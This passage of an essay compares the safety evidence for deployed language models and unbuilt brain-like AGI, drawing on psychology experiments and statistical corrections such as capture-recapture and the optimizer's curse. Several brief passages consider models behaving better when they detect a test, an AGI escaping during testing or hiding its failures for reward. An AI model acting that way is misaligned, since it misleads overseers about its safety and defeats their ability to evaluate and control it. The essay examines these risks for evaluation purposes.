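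The groups differed only in what they had seen of the same model, so the experiment isolates the effect of a visible record better than most. If the same effect applies here, language models will lose support as people watch them make mistakes, while brain-like AGI will keep whatever support it has. But the participants were choosing between a machine and a human, and people may judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. They may not be as harsh when the alternative is another machine.

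People sometimes prefer potential to achievement. Zakary Tormala, Jayson Jia and Michael Norton (2012) showed people statistics for a basketball player's first five professional seasons, presented either as his actual record or as a projection, and asked what he should earn in his sixth. People offered $5.25 million to the player with the projection and $4.26 million to the player with the actual record. In another experiment, Facebook users responded more to advertisements saying that a comedian could become the next big thing than to ones saying that he already had.

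Tormala and colleagues think that uncertainty makes people consider the evidence for a candidate more closely, which helps the candidate when that evidence is strong. By that reasoning, uncertainty should help a detailed and plausible design for brain-like AI more than a slogan. The preference for potential may be partly sensible, because a promising player might keep improving, but it would be less sensible for someone choosing a system to control a power station tomorrow.

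Norton, Frost and Ariely (2007) reported a related finding about people, though it has held up badly. Participants read lists of four to ten traits describing a person, and those who read longer lists liked the person less. The researchers argued that each new trait is another chance to notice a difference from oneself, and that after noticing one, people interpret later traits less kindly. If this applied to AI, publishing more about language models would make people like them less, even if most of the information was neutral.

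Reis and colleagues (2011) tested the idea with real conversations. Pairs of strangers who talked for longer, or chatted more often online, liked each other more, felt more comfortable together and thought the other person was more responsive. In 2013 Johannes Ullrich and colleagues returned to lists of traits and did not find that longer lists reduced liking. These findings make the 2007 result a poor basis for predictions about AI. Reis's experiments do suggest that it matters whether people learn about a system through something like a conversation, as regular users of Claude do, or from a list, as readers of its system card do.

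### Preferring what is known

Other experiments suggest that the unbuilt system will look worse. Fox and Tversky (1995) asked Stanford students how much they would pay to guess the colour of a chip drawn from a bag and win $100 if they were right. One bag held 50 red and 50 black chips, and the other held 100 red and black chips in unknown proportions. Because the students could choose which colour to guess, they had no reason to prefer either bag.

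Students who saw both bags offered an average of $24.34 for the known one and $14.85 for the unknown one. Students who saw only one bag offered $17.94 if it was the known one and $18.42 if it was the unknown one. Fox and Tversky concluded that people dislike unknown odds mainly when a comparison reminds them how little they know.

Comparing a language model with a brain-like AGI is like considering both bags together in this experiment. We would therefore expect people to judge brain-like AGI less favorably in the comparison than if they considered it alone. Sanbonmatsu and Kardes's work supports the same prediction, because a fuller description of one option draws attention to what is missing from the description of the other. A person who hears only about the unbuilt system may be too generous to it, then become too harsh after seeing a table in which its column is empty.

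Later work has weakened Fox and Tversky's result. Clare Chow and Rakesh Sarin (2001) found that people still preferred known odds when they saw the bets separately, although less strongly. The preference also seems to depend on having something to win, since Martin Kocher and colleagues (2018) reproduced it for moderately likely gains but not for losses. Safety is mostly about losses, so it isn't clear that people comparing the dangers of two AI systems would show the same preference.

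People may also favour a thing because it exists. In *The Existence Bias*, Eidelman, Crandall and Pattershall (2009) found that people rated an existing state of affairs more highly than an alternative. Participants rated a galaxy's shape as more attractive when the researchers told them that more galaxies looked like it. Rating a galaxy doesn't involve switching from anything, so the drawbacks of switching can't explain this. In related experiments published a year later, people viewed acupuncture more favourably if they had read that it was older.

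Age and popularity can be real evidence. A treatment used for 2,000 years probably isn't lethal to most patients, and years of use can show that a language model doesn't cause frequent catastrophes. The judgments about galaxies can't be justified this way. To the extent that people treat existence itself as a merit, they will judge language models too favorably, which may partly offset the harm that visible failures do to the models' reputation. None of these experiments measured the two effects together, so adding up their sizes wouldn't give the net bias.

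### From students to AI researchers

Most participants in these experiments were students or other members of the public who spent a few minutes on a question. AI researchers spend years on theirs, and their critics quickly list the possibilities they have left out. Byrnes's readers, for example, proposed character training and hybrid designs as ways his prediction might fail. This should reduce the effect of forgetting a branch, but it could increase the effect of a long list.

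Expertise didn't protect the doctors, forecasters or search planners from the errors that detail causes, and it only partly protected the mechanics. It may protect AI researchers even less when they judge a brain-like AGI. Mechanics have seen hundreds of cars that wouldn't start and found out why, but nobody has that kind of experience with a machine that doesn't exist. Knowing a lot about language models may also make researchers more confident without making their forecasts more accurate.

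Slovic and colleagues cite an example of expert overconfidence. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 percent chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and their errors were independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. Their errors were probably not independent, because they had similar training, but many AI researchers also have similar training.

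These results don't show that a particular researcher is biased. LeCun may be confident in guardrails because he neglects missing information, as people tend to, or because he understands planners better than his critics do. Random error in people's estimates could also produce some of the patterns that psychologists attribute to memory and attention. Evidence that doctors make an error on average is a reason to check a researcher's argument, but we still have to judge that argument on its merits.

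Psychologists could test AI researchers directly by giving them all the same list of safety results, but telling half that the results came from a deployed model and the other half that they were forecasts for an unbuilt one. If the group given forecasts rated its system as safer, the difference would be hard to justify, because forecasts are less certain than measurements.

Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break broad categories into parts and to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. For AI, this would mean assessing language models and brain-like AGI under the same headings, such as deception, escape, misuse and failure to accept correction, and recording under each what has been measured, what has only been argued and what is unknown. If the headings all come from tests of language models, the list will leave out faults that only a brain-like AGI could have, and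 the people using it probably won't notice.

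## Statistical models of unequal evidence

Someone with none of the biases in these experiments could still get the comparison wrong by taking every published number at face value, even if she does the arithmetic correctly. She will see fewer faults in a system that nobody can test, and the most extreme safety scores will tend to belong to the designs that people know least about. Two simple statistical models explain how this happens and suggest corrections. All inputs to these models are made up for illustration, except figures attributed to a named source.

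### Faults found and faults present

The first model extends to unbuilt systems the rule that a count of published faults depends on how thoroughly people search:

faults found = faults present × share detected

In a hypothetical example, testers find 40 faults in a built system, which is 80 percent of the total, so the system has about 50. Reviewers of an unbuilt system have only a description to read, and they find 3. If they detect 5 percent of its faults, it has about 60, more than the built system. If they detect 10 percent, it has about 30. The ranking changes at 6 percent. The threshold might differ in a real comparison, but nobody could find out whether the reviewers' detection rate was above or below it without building the system and counting the faults they missed.

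Chance makes the small count even less useful. Even if the reviewers were known to detect exactly 5 percent of faults, a 95 percent confidence interval for the unbuilt system's total would run from about 12 to about 175. The 40 faults the testers found narrow the estimate for the built system to between roughly 43 and 58.

The share detected can change quickly in practice. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, a scan of the Firefox browser with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in version 148. A scan with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview then led to fixes for 271 in version 150. The browser can't have become twelve times worse in two releases, so most of the 271 were presumably there all along. (The scans covered different releases and may have involved different amounts of work, so the ratio isn't a clean measure of how much better the second model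 was.)

With a built system, engineers can estimate the share of faults they detect by using capture–recapture, a method from ecology. Two teams search independently and then compare lists. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ faults, and m of these are on both lists, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m. For example, if one team finds 40 faults, the other finds 25, and 20 are on both lists, the estimate is 40 × 25 / 20 = 50.

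The method fails for a design on paper because it assumes that reviewers miss faults independently. Two reviewers who read the same description and hold the same theory may both list the same 3 faults. The formula then estimates the total as 3 × 3 / 3 = 3, which implies that they found every fault.

A count also ignores how much each fault matters. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that ten defects behind an obscure settings menu threaten fewer users than one defect on the sign-in screen. They would rather estimate the chance that the next user meets a fault nobody has seen yet. For this they use a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Turing:

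chance of a new kind of fault ≈ s / n

The chance that the next observation reveals a new kind of fault is about s/n, where n is the number of observations and s is the number of kinds of fault seen exactly once. If 1,000 test sessions produce 8 such kinds, the chance is about 0.8 percent. The formula works because the kinds of fault testers have seen once are the best guide to those they haven't seen. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, says that almost all the information about undiscovered species comes from the rare ones already found.

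The estimate s/n is conservative only on average, though Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call it a conservative upper bound. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, it was at least as high as the true chance in 53 percent of samples.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a firmer guarantee. The developer chooses the bound's confidence level, such as 95 percent, and the bound stays valid however often the developer checks it to decide whether to continue testing. The researchers tried it on records of real coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish that the next session had less than a 10 percent chance of showing a new kind of failure.

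That is a lot of testing for a weak guarantee, partly because the 538 categories are so narrow. The guarantee also treats a trivial new failure the same as a disastrous one, and it holds only if the agent behaves in tests as it will in use, which may not be true of language models that recognise when they are being tested.

Li and colleagues note that, without assumptions, the only upper bound on the chance of an unseen kind of failure in a system nobody has run is 100 percent. The same would be true of a perfectly harmless machine before its first test, so the bound is no evidence that brain-like AGI is dangerous.

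### Choosing among noisy estimates

A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post by Luke Muehlhauser, describes a game with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One estimate is exact, at 50 coins. The other nine are noisy, and the highest is 60, although the reader put only 45 coins in each of those boxes. Most people would be tempted by the 60, but with nine noisy estimates, at least one was likely to be far too high.

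Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved that a company that always builds its cheapest-looking design isn't a special case. Anyone who picks the best of several unbiased estimates should generally expect to be disappointed. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out the proof briefly. Let V be an option's estimate and μ its true value. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. Then

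Vᵢ − μᵢ ≥ Vᵢ − μⱼ ≥ Vⱼ − μⱼ

The first step holds because j is truly best, and the second because i has the highest estimate. Since the estimates are unbiased, the last quantity averages zero, so the first quantity must average zero or more.

The average disappointment grows with the number of options. When all the options have the same true value and their estimates are independent and equally noisy, it is 0.85 standard deviations for three options, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. It is smaller when some options are better than others, though not by as much as Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, their 2007 correction raised the average from 0.22 to 0.54.

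In this hypothetical example, one built AI system and five unbuilt designs are all equally safe. Each gets a safety score equal to its true safety plus an independent, normally distributed error. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for the built system, which people have tested, and 2 for the designs. Both numbers are invented.

One of the five unbuilt designs will look safest about 96 percent of the time. This is mostly because there are five of them. Even if all six scores were equally accurate, one of the five would come top 83 percent of the time. The noisier scores account for the rest, and they also make the best-looking design seem much safer than it is, by about 2.3 points on average.

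Normal errors are symmetrical, so an unbuilt design will also look most dangerous about 96 percent of the time, and its score will be about 2.3 points too low on average. Somebody looking for a replacement for language models would discuss the top design, and somebody looking for threats would discuss the bottom one. They could disagree completely even though they used the same unbiased scores.

If one built system were compared with only one unbuilt design, each would look safer half the time. The bias toward one side comes entirely from choosing which design to discuss. To check whether it affects a particular comparison, readers should therefore ask how many designs the writer considered and why the writer chose this one.

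The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in a blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the curse makes estimates too optimistic but doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong decision. If all the scores are equally noisy and the options come from the same population, the highest score is still the best bet. The person who took the box marked 60 lost five coins because the estimates were not equally noisy, and estimates in AI aren't either.

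A theory can cause the same problem if people use it both to choose a design and to evaluate it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a mathematical example where no policy produces a gain, yet the fitted model predicts one for the policy that people choose with it. LeCun uses his theory of planning both to recommend his architecture and to argue that it is safe, so an error in the theory would affect both the choice and the evaluation.

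### Shrinking a score towards the average

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to trust each score only as much as its accuracy warrants. They call this "disciplined skepticism", and in the simplest case it uses a single weight.

Suppose the true safety of systems of some general type varies around a mean m with variance τ². This is the prior, meaning what one would believe about a system before seeing its score. The score V equals the true safety μ plus an error with variance σ². If both are normal, the probability of any particular μ, once V is known, is proportional to

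exp[ −(μ − m)² / 2τ² − (V − μ)² / 2σ² ]

The most probable μ is the one that makes this largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives (μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ², and solving for μ gives

corrected score = m + w(V − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

An exact score has σ² = 0 and a weight of 1, so it needs no correction. A very noisy score has a weight near 0, so its corrected value is close to the mean. The remaining uncertainty has variance wσ².

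The table applies this to three invented scores, with a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1. Higher scores mean greater safety.

| System | Score | Error variance | Weight | Corrected score | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Unbuilt, hopeful assessment | +1.5 | 4 | 0.2 | +0.3 | 0.8 |
| Unbuilt, alarming assessment | −3 | 4 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.8 |

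On the hopeful assessment, the unbuilt system is 2 points ahead before the correction and 0.7 ahead after it. On the alarming assessment, it is 2.5 points behind before the correction and 0.2 behind after it. The variances of the two systems add up to 1, so the corrected chance that the unbuilt system is truly safer is Φ(0.7), or about 76 percent, on the hopeful assessment and Φ(−0.2), or about 42 percent, on the alarming one, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The two assessments still favour different systems, but neither is close to conclusive.

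Websites that rank products by customer reviews have to solve the same problem. *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes how the site BeerAdvocate treats every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average, which was then 3.66 out of 5. GiveWell's example compares a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. With BeerAdvocate's figures, the new restaurant would drop to 3.97 and the older one to 4.70. The number of extra reviews, ten, corresponds to σ²/τ² for a single review.

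GiveWell also noticed that BeerAdvocate did not explain why it chose ten. GiveWell believed that the site had once used a larger number, and that lesser-known beers overtook mainstream ones when the site lowered it.

### When uncertainty should count against a system

A corrected score is an average, so a possible disaster and an equally large possible benefit cancel out. People deciding whether to release an AI system may not want to weigh them equally.

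Suppose a true safety value below −2 is a catastrophe. On the hopeful assessment, the unbuilt system's true safety has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.89, so its chance of catastrophe is about 0.5 percent. The built system has a worse mean, −0.4, but a standard deviation of only 0.45, so its chance is about 0.02 percent. The unbuilt system is therefore probably safer but nearly 30 times as likely to be catastrophic. On the alarming assessment, the unbuilt system's chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent.

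Whether this should change the decision depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. The unbuilt system's average advantage is 0.7 points, and its extra chance of catastrophe is about 0.49 percentage points. A catastrophe would therefore have to be about 140 points (0.7 / 0.0049) worse than its score already implies to cancel the advantage. That is a large penalty, since one point is the standard deviation of true safety among these systems. It would be reasonable for human extinction but high for a wave of fraud.

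Some people would go further and say that any chance of a large enough loss decides the question. GiveWell has an answer to arguments of this form. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and somebody claims a score of −X with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The corrected score is −X/(X² + 1). A claim of −3 becomes −0.3 and a claim of −10 becomes about −0.1, so more extreme claims move the estimate less.

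This is a good reply to a stranger who makes up a huge number, but it does not eliminate the danger. After the correction, the claim of −10 still leaves a 2.8 percent chance of a score below −2, because discarding a worthless estimate returns the reader to the prior, which already gives a 2.3 percent chance. The error variance also has to be based on the quality of the argument, not on how alarming the claim is.

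Chances as small as 0.02 percent also depend heavily on the assumption of normal errors. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance for each system that the whole model is wrong, in which case true safety has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The built system's chance of catastrophe rises to about 0.27 percent and the unbuilt system's to about 0.75 percent, so the ratio drops from nearly 30 to less than 3. The unbuilt system is still riskier, but the factor of 30 is too sensitive to the model's assumptions to count as a finding.

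Uncertainty about a system's safety can be a reason to test it, even though it is also a reason not to release it. If perfectly reliable tests could reveal how safe both systems are, a developer could keep the safer one. Even on the alarming assessment, the unbuilt system has a 42 percent chance of being safer, so testing both would raise the expected safety of the final choice by 0.31 points compared with keeping the built system. This calculation also assumes that the tests are harmless. Most of the benefit could disappear if a brain-like AGI could escape during testing or behave well until after its release.

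### What the correction depends on

The unbuilt system's corrected score gives a weight of 0.2 to its original score and 0.8 to the prior mean. Changing the prior mean by one point therefore changes the corrected score by 0.8 points, which is more than the gap between the systems on the hopeful assessment.

The choice of prior mean can reverse the verdict even when the formula is used correctly. A reader who relies on the record of pioneer plants might give unbuilt designs a prior mean of −1. The hopeful score of +1.5 then becomes −0.5, and the chance that the unbuilt system is safer falls from 76 to 46 percent. A reader who relies on the record of recombinant DNA might choose +1. The alarming score of −3 then becomes +0.2, and the chance rises from 42 to 73 percent.

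The prior should come from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new one that their results help predict it. GiveWell could not decide whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charities, and it didn't have the figures for any of them. Brain-like AGI could be grouped with new technologies, reinforcement learning agents or human beings, and these classes suggest different priors.

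Muehlhauser's post calls the Bayesian solution rather straightforward. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, replies that this solution usually can't work for novel causes because the data for the prior don't exist. The analyst argues that ignorance is not a probability distribution, and recommends using several different models and testing them where possible.

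The criticism is fair, and neither 76 percent nor 42 percent should be presented as a measurement. But comparing the raw scores doesn't avoid the problem, because it gives both scores a weight of 1, which is the least defensible choice when one of them comes from a description. It is better to try several priors and check whether the verdict stays the same. Readers should be told that in this case it changes with the prior.

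Statisticians often estimate the prior from the scores themselves, as Smith and Winkler also suggest. If five designs had scores with a variance of 5, that variance would be the sum of τ² and σ². The weight would be 0.2 if τ² were 1 and σ² were 4, but 0.8 if the two values were swapped. Telling these cases apart requires separate information about the errors, and machines that nobody has built have no outcomes to compare with the scores. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), the correction is no longer unbiased if the assumed prior differs from the true one. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, who work on online experiments at Meta, add in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) that Bayesian methods are arguably most sensitive to the prior when people use the same data to choose an option and to evaluate it.

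The six equally safe systems show how this can go wrong. Their true safety didn't vary, so the right τ² was 0 and the right correction was to ignore every score. A reader who assumed a τ² of 1 would shrink the top-scoring design's average score from 2.3 to about 0.5, which is still too optimistic.

Errors can also be correlated. Smith and Winkler describe two equally good options, each with an estimate that is too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, an overestimated option wins 75 percent of the time. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the winner's estimate is right on average. Designs for brain-like AI share many assumptions, so their errors may be closer to the matching case. If the five unbuilt designs' errors had a correlation of 0.75, one of them would look safest about 73 percent of the time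 instead of 96.

This reduces the effect of choosing among designs, but if the shared assumption is wrong, all five scores are wrong together, and a reader may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

The corrected scores also assume that test results contain random error but no bias. If the built system behaves better when it detects signs of a test, its score is too high, and shrinkage doesn't remove this error. Suppose the tests overstate its score by half a point. The score should then be −1, which shrinks to −0.8, and the unbuilt system has a 58 percent chance of being the safer one, even on the alarming assessment.

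Byrnes could object that an error variance of 4 is too large for his score, because he thinks theory can predict the behaviour of brain-like AGI more accurately than that. If he is right, the variance should be smaller, and the answer changes a great deal.

| Error variance of the unbuilt system's score | +1.5 becomes | Chance it is safer | −3 becomes | Chance it is safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.3 | 76% | −0.6 | 42% |
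| 1 | +0.75 | 92% | −1.5 | 9% |
| 0.25 | +1.2 | 99% | −2.4 | Less than 0.1% |

In the last row, the theory is as reliable as the built system's tests, and the comparison is almost settled. Much of the dispute between Byrnes and his critics is about which row applies. A good reason to choose the last row would be that the same theory had correctly predicted how related systems would behave before anyone ran them, including some results its opponents would have bet against. A writer's confidence isn't a good reason, since LeCun was confident that errors would multiply until long answers from language models became useless.

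Byrnes's claim assumes no new alignment techniques, so his theory might be very accurate about a machine built without them and still leave wide uncertainty about the one that somebody eventually builds. If the theory's error variance is 0.25 and the unknown techniques add 2, the total variance for the finished machine is 2.25.

The right correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes several aims, including estimating the value of the chosen option and limiting regret over the choice, and finds that no single method is best for all of them. A regulator who wants to know how safe an approved system is may need a different calculation from a funder choosing what to study next.

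### A procedure for a fair comparison

These models can't supply the missing numbers, but they suggest what a writer should state before comparing a language model with a brain-like AGI.

1. Give both systems the same capability. Brain-like AGI has human abilities by definition, so the fair rival is a future language model with the same abilities, and not the one on sale today. If no language model could ever reach that level, as Byrnes believes, the writer should say so and treat it as a separate claim. A weaker brain-like system would be the fair rival for today's models.

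2. Put both at the same stage of development. Descriptions belong with descriptions and prototypes with prototypes. When only one system exists, the writer can forecast how both would perform in their first year of wide use, which at least makes both sides forecasts, and then give the language model's forecast a smaller error because it has test results behind it.

3. Make the same allowance for mitigations. Either both systems go without them, or both get what their developers would plausibly have by the time of release. The probability that somebody finds a working technique for brain-like AGI should appear as a number of its own, so that readers who disagree with it can put in theirs.

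4. State a range. It should cover the share of faults detected, the prior and the error variance, and the writer should report whether the verdict changes anywhere inside it. The chance of catastrophe needs a separate line, because the system with the better average may have the worse tail. The writer should also list the other designs considered and explain the choice of this one.

5. Name the test that would change the verdict. Somebody whom no result could move has in effect given their own argument an error variance of zero. A pessimist about brain-like AGI might choose an agent that learns entirely from reward, with no human text, and check whether it reports its own failures when hiding them would earn more. An optimist might choose a planner with guardrails, lengthen its tasks from seconds to days, and name in advance the rate of violations that would count as failure.
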